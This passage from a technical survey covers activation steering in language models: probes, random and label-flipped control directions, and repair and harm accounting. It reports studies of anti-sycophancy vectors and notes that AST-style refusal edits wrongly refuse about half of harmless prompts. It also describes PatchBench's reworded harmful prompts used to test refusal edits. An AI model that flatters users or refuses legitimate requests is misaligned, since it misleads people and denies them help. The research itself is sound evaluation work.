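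For ChainSearch, there may be no useful direction, the researchers may have chosen poor strengths, or the small model may have been unable to solve the failed puzzles. The last two possibilities are easier to test. The researchers could choose strengths on several thousand validation puzzles and have the model attempt each failed puzzle many times to see whether it ever succeeds.

A decoder that recovers the right answer when the model errs may be using only information already in the output. On a yes/no test, for example, a decoder that reverses the output would be right on all of the model's errors. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes the general point with a formal counterexample. It also compares two decoders on binding errors, one using the model's final internal state and the other using only its scores for the candidates.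 On errors from late in training, it found no advantage for the internal state. In such cases the right answer may have been a close second, which would already be visible in the model's own scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tracked probe-guided steering through the training of two Pythia models. Steering had almost no overall benefit early in training and a larger one later. The probe became more accurate over the same period, but the models may also have become more sensitive to steering, and the two effects can't be separated with the saved data.

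### Using a probe to choose or withhold answers

A probe can help decide which answers to trust even if it can't guide a correction. Liu trained a correctness probe on finished responses to the training questions and applied it to the 1,273 test questions. Its AUROC was 0.610 (interval 0.577 to 0.642), compared with 0.569 for the best of five simple measures based on the model's output probabilities and activations. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

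If the system answers only the 60% of questions on which the probe is most confident, its accuracy on them is 72.3%, up from 66.8% on the full set. But for every 100 questions, it withholds 40 answers, about 23 of them right and 17 wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and on whether someone else can handle the unanswered questions.

The probe can also choose among several answers. When the model answered each test question ten times and the probe picked one answer, accuracy rose by 5.3 points to 70.7%. Taking the most common answer, which needs no probe, reached 72.7%. With three answers per question, the probe reached 70.6% and the most common answer 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both methods beat every steering vector Liu tried, but they require the model to generate several answers per question.

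Steering can also make models abstain directly, as in the trivia experiment described earlier. Sadeghi and Becker used 4,000 questions to build the vector that steers towards "unknown". They took the average activation on questions where none of six attempts was right and subtracted the average on questions where at least one was. The models had declined to answer most of the questions in the first group, so the vector largely represents the difference between declining and answering correctly.

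They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it repeated it in at least four. For both groups, none of the attempts was right. The table shows how much more often the models declined to answer with the vector added:

| Original answer | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | +44 points | +30 | +18 |
| Confident error | +5 | +4 | +2 |
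| Right answer | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The vector withheld many uncertain errors but left most of the confident ones in place, which users are least likely to catch by noticing inconsistent answers.

Sadeghi and Becker also looked at questions that a model had answered wrongly but got right on at least one further attempt. The vector corrected about eight of 71 such answers for Llama, about one of 33 for Qwen and about one of 35 for Gemma. A random vector with the same side effect corrected about four for Llama, two for Qwen and three for Gemma.

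## Random, shuffled and reversed directions as controls

In Sadeghi and Becker's trivia experiment, a random vector corrected slightly more of Qwen's and Gemma's wrong answers than the trained vector did. Without that comparison, the trained vector's few corrections would have seemed to come from its training.

Random vectors are the most common control in steering research, but there are others:

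| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Everything learned from the examples and their labels | The length of the edit |
| Random direction within the main activation subspace | The particular direction that the labels picked out | The length, and the directions along which activations vary most |
| Direction rebuilt after randomly flipping which member of each pair counts as positive | The consistent orientation of the pairs | The examples, the method, the length and often much of the original direction |
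| Exact reverse of the vector | The sign | The length, and every association the vector contains |

### Matching directions by their effect on neutral text

Most researchers give their random directions the same length as the steering vector, but directions of equal length can affect a model's output very differently. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that the effect differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions. A steering vector can easily outperform a random direction that barely affects the output.

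Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, instead give each direction whatever strength produces the same change in the model's predictions on neutral text. They measure the change by KL divergence:

KL = sum over tokens w of p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the probability of token w before the edit, and q(w) is its probability afterwards. An edit that changes the probabilities of two words from 50% each to about 71% and 29% gives a KL of 0.1, the value Luo and colleagues aimed for.

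For small edits, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the approximation

KL ≈ ½ α² (v · Gv)

where the matrix G describes how the later layers turn a change in the activation into a change in the predictions. Two vectors of equal length can therefore have very different KL values. Suppose one raises a behaviour score by 2 with a KL of 0.4, and another of the same length raises it by 1 with a KL of 0.1. The first looks twice as good. Halving its strength cuts its KL to 0.1 and its effect to about 1, so at equal KL the two are equally effective.

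Matching by KL also sets the strength without behaviour labels:

1. Choose neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and a target KL. Luo and colleagues accepted values from 0.09 to 0.11, measured over 16 tokens.
2. For the steering vector and each control, search for the strength that reaches the target on those prompts.
3. Freeze the strengths, and only then measure the behaviour.

This search doesn't use gold labels, but trying several KL targets and keeping the one with the best test score would. The KL is matched only on the neutral text, so two directions with the same KL there may disturb the task prompts by different amounts.

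Raj provides evidence that the choice of random control matters. In 109 combinations of model, behaviour and frozen setting, Raj compared the steering vector with 20 random directions of equal length and 20 matched by KL on prompts about other behaviours. Pooled over four models, the vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length directions in 96% of cases, but beat the 97.5th percentile of the KL-matched directions in only 84%. These percentages are rough because each case had only 20 controls of each type, but matching by length seems to have made some of the vectors look better than they were.

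### An anti-sycophancy vector and 960 controls

Luo and colleagues tested a difference-of-means vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They added it at layer 28 and measured, on 128 items, how much it raised the logit of the intended answer relative to the alternative. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds: fully random, random within the eight directions along which activations vary most, and label-flipped. They fixed the pass threshold before the final run.

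The vector raised the score by 4.23 on average:

| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the vector | Adjusted p | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Label-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

If k controls do at least as well as the vector, the unadjusted p-value is (k + 1)/321. Luo and colleagues then corrected for three comparisons and required p below 0.01. The label-flipped comparison narrowly failed because four controls did at least as well as the vector. Given the other two results, it would have passed if only two had.

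The full test also covered the items that the vector affected worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, roughly the 5th percentile, had to exceed the same statistic for the controls. It was −1.5 and failed against all three kinds of control, with adjusted p-values from 0.79 to 0.97. Luo and colleagues don't know how large an effect must be for this part of the test to detect it, so they don't treat the failure as evidence against specificity. Still, the average effect doesn't show that the vector moved the score by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction on at least seven items.

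The exact reverse lowered the score by 3.90, so the effect depends strongly on the sign. Random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering vector's 4.23. A random direction and its reverse are equally likely, so any part of the effect that changes sign with the direction averages out, and the 1.12 must come from disturbing the model at all. For the steering vector, the part that doesn't depend on the sign is only (4.23 − 3.90)/2, about 0.17.

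However, a direction can differ a lot from the vector and still have most of its effect. Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 controls and grouped them by their cosine with the vector:

| Average cosine with the vector | Effect, as a share of the vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with a cosine of 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees, still had nearly three quarters of the effect. The groups mix different kinds of control, and the data come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact curve may not hold elsewhere.

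*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a steering vector's success doesn't single out one direction. To a first approximation, adding any direction that doesn't affect the output leaves the steering effect unchanged. In the paper's experiments on traits such as formality and politeness, adding a random perpendicular direction of length 1 made little difference. This is weaker evidence if the original vector was much longer, because adding a vector of length 1 would then change little in any case.

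Luo and colleagues also built directions from the gradient of the behaviour score. A direction with a cosine of only 0.07 to the gradient raised the score by 2.92, more than the best of the 320 random directions (2.78). The useful part of this direction encodes only which answer to favour. A direction can therefore beat random ones without information about truth or sycophancy, just as Gao and colleagues' gradient vector promoted an answer letter without information about social norms.

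### Why label-flipped directions resemble the original

Let d_i be the positive activation minus the negative one in pair i. The steering vector is the average of these differences. To build a label-flipped control, a researcher tosses a coin for each pair, flips the sign of d_i if the coin lands tails, then averages the results and rescales to a standard size.

The original direction cancels out when averaged over many such controls, but a single control often still has a large component along it or its reverse. In Luo and colleagues' test, the four controls that beat the vector were close to copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93.

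The reason becomes clear from the sizes involved. Let u be the mean direction, scaled to length 1, and let ε_i be +1 or −1 depending on the coin. The part of the flipped average that lies along u is

(1/n) · sum of ε_i (d_i · u)

It is zero on average, and its typical size is the root mean square of d_i · u, divided by √n. The typical length of the whole flipped average is the root mean square of ‖d_i‖, also divided by √n, because the products between different pairs cancel on average. Dividing the first by the second gives the diagnostic that Luo and colleagues call A:

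A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

A² is the share of the pairs' total squared length that lies along the mean direction u, and A approximates the standard deviation of the cosine between a flipped direction and the original. The number of pairs cancels out because adding pairs shortens the flipped average and its component along u in the same proportion, and rescaling then restores the full length.

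Take four pairs whose differences each have length 1 along a shared direction and length 1 along a direction that no other pair uses. The mean is (1, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Flipping the last pair gives (½, ¼, ¼, ¼, −¼), which has a cosine of 0.79 with the mean. All the possible outcomes are:

| Pairs flipped | Probability | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0 |
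| 3 | 4/16 | −0.79 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −1 |

Five of the 16 outcomes, or 31%, have a cosine above 0.5, and A is 0.79. With 10,000 pairs of the same kind, A is still 0.71 and 28% of flipped directions have a cosine above 0.5. Disagreement between the pairs lowers these figures. If each private part were three times as long as the shared part, A would be about 0.32 for a large sample, and only about 4% of flipped directions would have a cosine above 0.5.

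The control is therefore hardest to interpret when the pairs agree well, which is when researchers would expect a good vector. If all the differences pointed exactly the same way, A would be 1 and every flipped direction would be either the original or its reverse. About half the controls would then tie with the vector, so no vector could pass.

For the anti-sycophancy vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation of the cosine was 0.58. Luo and colleagues also computed A for 21 combinations of model, dataset and layer, all using models from two related Qwen series. A ranged from 0.42 to 0.98, and between 15% and 48% of simulated flipped directions had a cosine of at least 0.5.

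Raj's results fit this explanation. Label-flipped directions had an average effect close to zero, but the steering vector beat their 97.5th percentile in only 72% of cases, fewer than for either kind of random direction. Individual label-flipped directions can have strong effects, but those close to the original cancel those close to its reverse in the average. The shuffled vector that still worked for Yuan and Vlachos may be a similar case.

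The p-value is still valid despite this resemblance. If the orientation of every pair is arbitrary, the original set of signs is one of the equally likely outcomes. But we can learn little about the vector from a failed comparison when many of the controls are nearly identical to it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines with the result, which requires no further runs of the model.

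Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim build control directions from unrelated web text by averaging 30 differences between randomly paired activations. These directions vary as real activations do, but because they don't come from the behaviour's own pairs, they can't control for peculiarities of those pairs.

### Positive controls and the randomization assumption

Luo and colleagues checked that a vector can pass their full test by running it on vectors for two other purposes: continuing English text in French and making text less toxic. They used Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 items and 999 controls of each kind. The French vectors met every requirement in both models, including the one for the worst-affected items. The detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

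In these runs, however, the researchers flipped exactly eight pairs in every block of 16 rather than tossing a coin for each pair. In the four-pair example, flipping exactly half always gives a cosine of zero. Balanced flipping should therefore produce fewer near-copies, making the comparison easier for a consistent vector to pass. The passes don't show that such a vector could also pass the coin-toss version.

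None of the three passes was robust to a small departure from the assumption that each pair is equally likely to point either way. Researchers usually describe such departures with a number Γ. The probability for each pair may then lie anywhere between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ), as *Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study* (2014) explains. Luo and colleagues used Γ = 1.10, which under this definition allows probabilities from 47.6% to 52.4%.

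This small bias adds up over many pairs. If each of 400 pairs has a 52.4% chance of pointing one way, on average 19 more pairs will point that way than the other. By chance alone, the difference would have a standard deviation of 20. As the number of pairs increases, the bias grows faster than the chance variation.

Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy pairs give a concrete reason to doubt the assumption. The positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes", so the pairs would share an orientation even if their activations contained no information about truth. Flipping a pair reverses both its truth label and its first word, so a vector could outperform the flipped directions because of either one.

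### Testing the vector when the user is right

A vector that merely makes a model disagree will seem to make it more truthful if the user is always wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore tested anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, each with one prompt where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. They used Qwen and DeepSeek and scored both complete answer choices and text continuations.

In all four combinations, the vector raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests a general tendency to oppose the user. The exception was Qwen with answer choices, but there the number of correct answers to users who were wrong went from 51 to 50 out of 64, despite the higher score.

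According to three human raters, steering increased the rate at which DeepSeek stated the correct fact in free-text answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 points when the user was right. Qwen's rate rose by 2 points when the user was wrong and did not change when the user was right. DeepSeek's vector therefore helped on free-text answers, although its scores on fixed answers suggested that it only made the model disagree with the user.

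The evidence was weaker on new data. The researchers built new vectors from a fact-checking dataset and tested them on 1,024 separate items. Of three models, only Qwen passed the test for a shift in the answer score, and none passed the test for accuracy.

### Equal-length comparisons and levels of claim

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used stricter controls than random directions. They gave models ten worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled among them, which made the task unclear. They then added a function vector, the kind of task vector mentioned earlier, to restore the task.

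The researchers tested one task per model: turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means the same gain for the right answer as replacing the last token's activation, after every remaining layer, with the one from the unshuffled prompt. All the directions had the same length:

| Direction added | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
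|---|---|---|
| The task's own vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Another task's vector | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Unshuffled minus shuffled activation, same prompt | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average of such differences from other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The task's own vector beat the random direction in both models. In Qwen, though, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so using only the random direction as a control would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to the task. The difference between the columns could come from the model or the task, and the study can't separate the two. Vectors of equal length may also produce different KL.

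The vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and unshuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. They had almost no effect when scaled down to the size of that difference, so they evidently did not work by recreating the activation that the model produces when it represents the task correctly.

Shih and colleagues ask for different evidence depending on the claim:

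| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The edit changes the output directly | Apply it at the final output and check the answer |
| Later computation responds to the edit | Apply it before later layers and check whether behaviour changes |
| The edit changes a value that the model computes with | Write in a different value, vary the next operation, and check that the new result follows from both |

A claim that an edit repairs a model's reasoning needs evidence of the last kind, and the researchers show that an edit can provide it. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down its state after each one, including a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the next state followed from the changed bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with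 about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they also changed the next move, the result changed to match, which a constant push towards one answer couldn't produce.

In one version of the task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases. But only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace where the researchers had edited the bit, so the two edits changed the activation in largely different ways even though they often gave the same answer.

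### A shuffle that keeps the confound

A vector that only raises the logit of "no" would also beat random directions, since these barely favour either answer, and reversing it would lower that logit. Both controls show that the direction matters, but not where it came from. Fitting a vector on the gold labels of the test items would make it more likely to beat both controls.

A better control keeps the suspected confound and removes only what the vector is supposed to contain. If the vector might encode the class of the question, a researcher can shuffle the labels "success" and "failure" separately within each class. In the earlier example, class C made up 20% of the successes and 70% of the failures, which gave v = r − 0.5u, where r is correctness and u is the class. With equal numbers of successes and failures, vectors rebuilt after this shuffle average 0.25r − 0.5u. They keep the whole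 class part and lose three quarters of the correctness part, so if the original vector works only through the class, it should do no better than the shuffled ones.

The method needs variation within each group. Luo and colleagues couldn't have used it to separate truth from the words "Yes" and "No", because every positive answer began with "No". It also can't separate correctness from the model's own choice on a task with two possible answers. If a model gets every contradiction wrong and every entailment right, shuffling within each class changes nothing, so every control is identical to the original vector.

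## Counting repaired, unrepaired and broken answers

A vector that beats random directions has a specific effect on the model's scores, but an average score doesn't show which answers changed. Researchers have to compare individual answers before and after an edit to judge whether it repairs errors.

### Paired answers

When a model answers the same questions with and without an edit, each question falls into one of four cells. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which is about correcting formal problem descriptions, gives an example with 20 items:

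| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 4 |

The number of right answers rises from 8 to 15. The repair rate is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and the harm rate is 1 out of 8, or 12.5%. McNemar's exact test uses only the nine changed answers to assess whether the gain could be due to chance. If each change were equally likely to be a repair or a break, like a fair coin toss, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 in either direction would be 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹, or 0.039.

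Two edits can have the same net gain and very different effects. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and each of two invented edits raises that number to 630:

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers made right | 40 | 200 |
| Right answers made wrong | 10 | 170 |
| Repair rate | 10% | 50% |
| Harm rate | 1.7% | 28.3% |
| McNemar p-value | below 0.0001 | about 0.13 |

Edits A and B both raise accuracy from 60% to 63%, but those figures don't show how the edits differ. Edit A changes a few answers, mostly for the better. Edit B changes more than a third of all answers, and its gain of 30 answers could easily be due to chance.

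Such cancellation is common when researchers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls the changed answers "flips" and reports rates of up to 13.6% in compressed models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared 1,707 pairs of results from original and compressed models. The two accuracies were identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

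*Accuracy is Not All You Need* also points out that, on a four-option question, any change to a right answer breaks it, while a random change to a wrong answer repairs it only a third of the time. A model that scores 60% would therefore have to change its wrong answers 4.5 times as often as its right ones to keep the same accuracy. Accuracy often does stay about the same, and one likely reason is that wrong answers change more easily than right ones. If so, a disturbance that contains no information about correctness will also repair some errors.

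*Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) notes that when a model is already accurate, a small harm rate can cancel a much larger repair rate. At 90% accuracy, a harm rate of 5% cancels a repair rate of 45%.

A small net change is also weak evidence that an edit is harmless. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, although 17.7% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Even if two such models were equally accurate, a researcher would need 2,730 problems to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other.

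### Four actions and five outcomes

With more than two possible answers, an edit can also replace one wrong answer with another. Li and Li study this in models that use external tools, such as a flight search. The model must first choose one of four actions: call the tool, ask the user for missing information, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. The questions come from *When2Call* (2025), a benchmark in which every question requires a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong.

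Li and Li call their procedure SAKIKO. It builds and applies an edit as follows:

1. Run the unedited model on 2,556 training questions and group its errors by the right action and the action it chose. One type of error, for example, is calling a tool when the model should say that it can't answer.
2. For each common type of error, train a trigger on activations at the end of the prompt. The trigger is a logistic classifier that separates these errors from all of the model's right answers.
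3. Build a vector for each type. In the main tests, this is the average direction in which a small change to the activation raises the right action's score fastest relative to the chosen one.
4. Choose the strength and the trigger's threshold on development data, then freeze everything.
5. On a new question, apply the trigger to the model's activation. If it fires, run the question again with the vector added at an earlier layer.

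Steps 1 to 4 use gold labels, but step 5 doesn't, so the edit is deployable. Li and Li then sort the results into five outcomes:

| Before the edit | After the edit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the chosen type | The same wrong action | Source retained |
| Error of the chosen type | The right action | Gold arrival |
| Error of the chosen type | Another wrong action | Other wrong |
| Right, and the trigger fired | Still right | Correct retained |
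| Right, and the trigger fired | Wrong | Broken |

The same change of action can lead to three of these outcomes. Suppose the edit makes a model ask the user a question instead of searching for flights. The edit repairs the answer if the user forgot to name a departure city. It only replaces one error with another if no available tool can handle the request, because the model should have said so. It breaks a right answer if the request was complete.

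Two rates describe what happens to the errors:

target-hit rate = gold arrivals / (gold arrivals + other wrong)

target gain = (gold arrivals − other wrong) / all errors of the type

The target-hit rate excludes errors that stay the same, so an edit that repairs three easy errors and leaves a hundred others unchanged scores 100%. The rate is also always 100% when there are only two actions, because any change to a wrong answer corrects it.

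Li and Li measure harm in two ways. They divide the number of broken answers either by all the answers that were right before the edit, or by only those on which the trigger fired. The second rate, for "touched" answers, can't be lower than the first.

### A net gain of 55 on Phi-3.5

In an early experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, the trigger fired on 293 of 548 test questions. The model had answered 200 of them wrongly and 93 correctly. Of the 200 wrong answers, the edit corrected 107, changed 46 to a different wrong answer and left 47 unchanged. It also broke 52 of the 93 correct answers.

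The correction repairs 107 answers and breaks 52, a net gain of 55 that raises accuracy by 10 points. The harm rate is 19.7% among all 264 right answers and 55.9% among the right answers the correction touched.

The edit therefore repaired 54% of the errors it touched and broke 56% of the right answers it touched. Because these rates are nearly equal, the gain came from the trigger, with errors making up 68% of the answers it selected. The earlier formula for net gain puts the break-even precision at 51%. Even with a stricter trigger threshold of 0.9, the edit broke more than half of the right answers it touched.

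Li and Li repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds, sometimes choosing new settings. The net gain was always between 53 and 67, but the number of broken answers ranged from 16 to 52. A repeat of the first run with the same code, seed and settings fired on 243 questions instead of 293 and broke 44 answers. The cause can't be determined from the surviving records.

When a trigger fires mostly on errors, even a random vector can raise accuracy, because changing a wrong answer cannot lower it. In Qwen2.5-7B, ten random directions had an average net gain of 25 and a maximum of 50, compared with 79 for the trained vectors. In Mistral-7B, random directions gained 29 on average, more than the trained vector's 12. A positive net gain is therefore poor evidence that the trained vector's specific direction caused the improvement.

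### A sealed test of three models

For the main test, Li and Li used one type of error, in which the model calls a tool when it should say that it can't answer. They fixed the vectors, thresholds, strengths and random controls before opening the 548 test questions. They also wrote down in advance what an edit had to achieve:

| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Errors of the chosen type | At least 30 |
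| Run with zero strength | Matches the unedited model exactly |
| Test run | No technical failure |
| Comparison with 59 random directions | p of at most 0.05 |
| Target gain | Above 0, including the whole 95% interval |
| Target-hit rate | Above 50%, including the whole 95% interval |
| Harm among all right answers | At most 5%, including the upper bound |

The last three rows each count as two conditions, one for the estimate and one for its interval, so there are ten in total. An edit must meet all ten. Two of them are equivalent, since the target gain is above zero exactly when the target-hit rate is above 50%.

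Only one of the three models passed:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the chosen type | 87 | 124 | 96 |
| Became right | 38 | 37 | 17 |
| Became another error | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Target-hit rate | 73.1% | 57.8% | 63.0% |
| Lower end of its interval | 60.4% | 45.6% | 44.4% |
| Touched right answers broken | 0 of 6 | 1 of 50 | 1 of 11 |
| Verdict | Passed | Declined | Declined |

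In all three models, the vector had a higher target gain than any of the 59 random directions. Those directions had the same length as the vector, so the earlier objection to matching by length applies here too.

Net gain would not have distinguished Qwen3-8B, which gained 40 answers, from Qwen3-4B, which gained 39. Qwen3-4B failed because the intervals for its target-hit rate and target gain were too wide. Li and Li estimate that it would take about 245 changed errors to confirm that a true target-hit rate of 58% is above half, and Qwen3-4B had 64. For a true rate of 73%, about 30 would be enough, and Qwen3-8B had 52.

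The different verdicts don't show that the edit works better in Qwen3-8B. The difference between the target-hit rates, 73.1% and 57.8%, has a p-value of about 0.08. The edit's strength may also matter, since Li and Li used the smallest strength that met their criteria on development data. In exploratory runs on Qwen3-4B, the target-hit rate varied from 53% to 91% depending on strength.

Fixed minimums can also be arbitrary. Li and Li excluded another model, Qwen3.5-9B, before steering it because it had 29 right answers of the required kind and the minimum was 30. When they later split the data in 30 other ways, the model met the minimum in 57% of the splits.

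### How much six right answers can show

Qwen3-8B's edit broke none of the model's 211 right answers, but the trigger fired on only six of them, so the other 205 couldn't change. Even if the edit had broken all six, the harm rate among all right answers would have been 2.8%, below the 5% limit, so the edit couldn't have failed the gate on its estimate of harm.

Its upper bound was no harder to meet, because Li and Li calculated it by repeatedly resampling the observed answers. If none of those answers is broken, no resample can contain a broken one, so the bound is always zero. They acknowledge this and also give an exact bound, which is 1.4% for 0 broken answers out of 211 and 39.3% for 0 out of 6.

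Without the trigger, the same vector broke 29 of 176 right answers (16.5%), and the net gain fell from 38 to 13. If each of the six right answers it was applied to with the trigger had the same chance of breaking, there would still be a 34% chance of seeing no breaks.

To show with 95% confidence that an edit breaks at most 5% of the right answers it touches, a researcher needs at least 59 such answers with no breaks, or 93 with one. None of the three models came close to qualifying. Qwen3-4B had the most evidence, with one break in 50 and an upper bound of 9.1%. (The main text gives its two harm rates as 1.3% and 5.7%, but the counts in the appendix imply 0.5% and 2.0%.)

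The harm rate among all right answers measures the overall damage on questions like those in the test. The harm rate among touched answers helps predict what happens if the mix of questions changes and the trigger starts firing on more right answers. A developer who sees only the first rate can't tell an edit that seldom breaks the answers it touches from one that often breaks them but rarely runs.

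### The vector compared with a shift of output scores

Qwen3-8B passed the gate, but that doesn't show that the vector repaired the reasoning behind the choice. Li and Li also tried adding a fixed amount to the output scores, with the same trigger and no change to the activations. It did almost as well:

| Qwen3-8B | Vector | Score shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that became right | 38 | 37 |
| Errors that became another error | 14 | 21 |
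| Target-hit rate | 73.1% | 63.8% |
| Right answers broken | 0 | 2 |
| Net gain, all types of error | 40 | 39 |

The vector changed fewer errors into other wrong actions than the score shift did, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19). In Qwen3-4B, the score shift repaired 44 errors and broke six right answers, while the vector repaired 37 and broke one. Li and Li had agreed in advance that if the score shift did as well as the vector, they would not claim that the vector produced behaviour a score shift can't.

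The choice of error type also favoured the vector. Li and Li set aside another type partly because the score shift had outperformed the vector on it during development. They disclose this and don't claim that vectors are better in general.

The similarity is less surprising given that the vector, like Gao and colleagues' gradient vector, comes from gradients of the action scores. In the sealed test, it always pushed towards the same action, which was to say "I can't answer". By the earlier definition, that is a label override, and the trigger limits where it applies.

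A constant push can still be useful if the model has a constant bias. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied the same benchmark and found that six models called tools too readily. They used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with calling a tool and with asking for more information. They then fitted

P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βm + β₀))

Here m is the average activation of the calling features minus that of the asking features. In Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability of a call was 89% at m = 0, when the two averages were equal. Shi and colleagues interpret β₀ as a built-in bias towards calling. To cancel it, they add a fixed vector intended to shift m by −β₀/β.

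This calculation uses the model's own choices, not gold labels. In Qwen3.5-4B, the vector raised accuracy from 37.8% to 51.1% on questions that didn't need a tool, and lowered it from 96.0% to 91.8% on questions that did. Overall accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Mistaken tool calls tended to have a smaller m than correct ones, so the same push reversed more of them. In the two Gemma models, m barely separated mistaken from correct calls, and the edit didn't help.

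The evidence for a built-in bias is weaker than the evidence that the shift helps. The two averages come from different sets of features, which may differ in typical size, so equal averages don't necessarily mean equal reasons for each action. But the result doesn't depend on there being a built-in bias, because moving a threshold can correct errors by itself, as in the earlier yes/no variant.

Li and Li's vector may work in the same way, but this is uncertain because the two studies used different models, and Shi and colleagues studied asking for information rather than declining to answer. The sealed test establishes only a reliable change in Qwen3-8B's behaviour on one type of error.

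### Rewordings and harmless neighbours

An edit can do well on all these counts and still work only on questions worded like those in the test. It can also damage answers to similar questions that the test leaves out. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) checks for both problems in edits that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The paper calls these edits "patches", but they are steering methods that don't copy activations from a donor.

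They collected 400 prompts that had led one of eight models to give usable harmful advice, with 50 prompts for each model. For each prompt, another language model wrote 29 variants:

- 19 harmful rewordings, including paraphrases, translations and versions with spelling mistakes. The model should refuse these.
- Five harmless prompts with the same structure as the original, and five that use its dangerous words innocently. The model should answer these.

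Canesse and colleagues tested four methods on four of the models. AST adds a fixed refusal vector to every prompt, and CAST adds the same vector only when a trigger fires. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of two vectors to each prompt. AlphaSteer uses a learned matrix designed to make the push vanish on harmless prompts. A classifier called WildGuard, which agreed with human raters on 92.6% of 202 sampled replies, decided whether each reply was a refusal. The averages over the four models were:

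| Edit | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | n/a |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 points |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |

The first column includes the original prompts, all of which had produced harmful answers. The unedited models already refused many of the rewordings, so the 72.5% refusal rate overstates what CAST contributed. CAST raised the refusal rate by 42 percentage points over the unedited models.

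AST refused harmful prompts more often than any other edit, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless ones. It would look like the best edit if it were judged only on the original prompts and their rewordings.

The MMLU score didn't reflect much of this damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but it lowered the share of harmless neighbours that the model didn't refuse from 97.1% to 70.8%. The trigger probably fired on few of the academic questions. If so, the MMLU score has the same weakness as a harm rate among all right answers, because most of the answers it counts had no chance of changing.

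The two kinds of harmless prompt also help show what an edit responds to. In Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer rarely refused harmless prompts that contained dangerous words but often refused those with the same structure as a harmful prompt. In Gemma-3-4B, CAST did more damage to prompts with dangerous words. A developer could use this to choose better training examples for the trigger.

The results depend little on which model wrote the variants. When Canesse and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large, the four methods ranked in the same order on both averages. But the test counts any reply to a harmless prompt as a success if it isn't a refusal, even if the reply is wrong or incoherent. AST lost 16.5 points on MMLU, which suggests it may have damaged some of those replies too.

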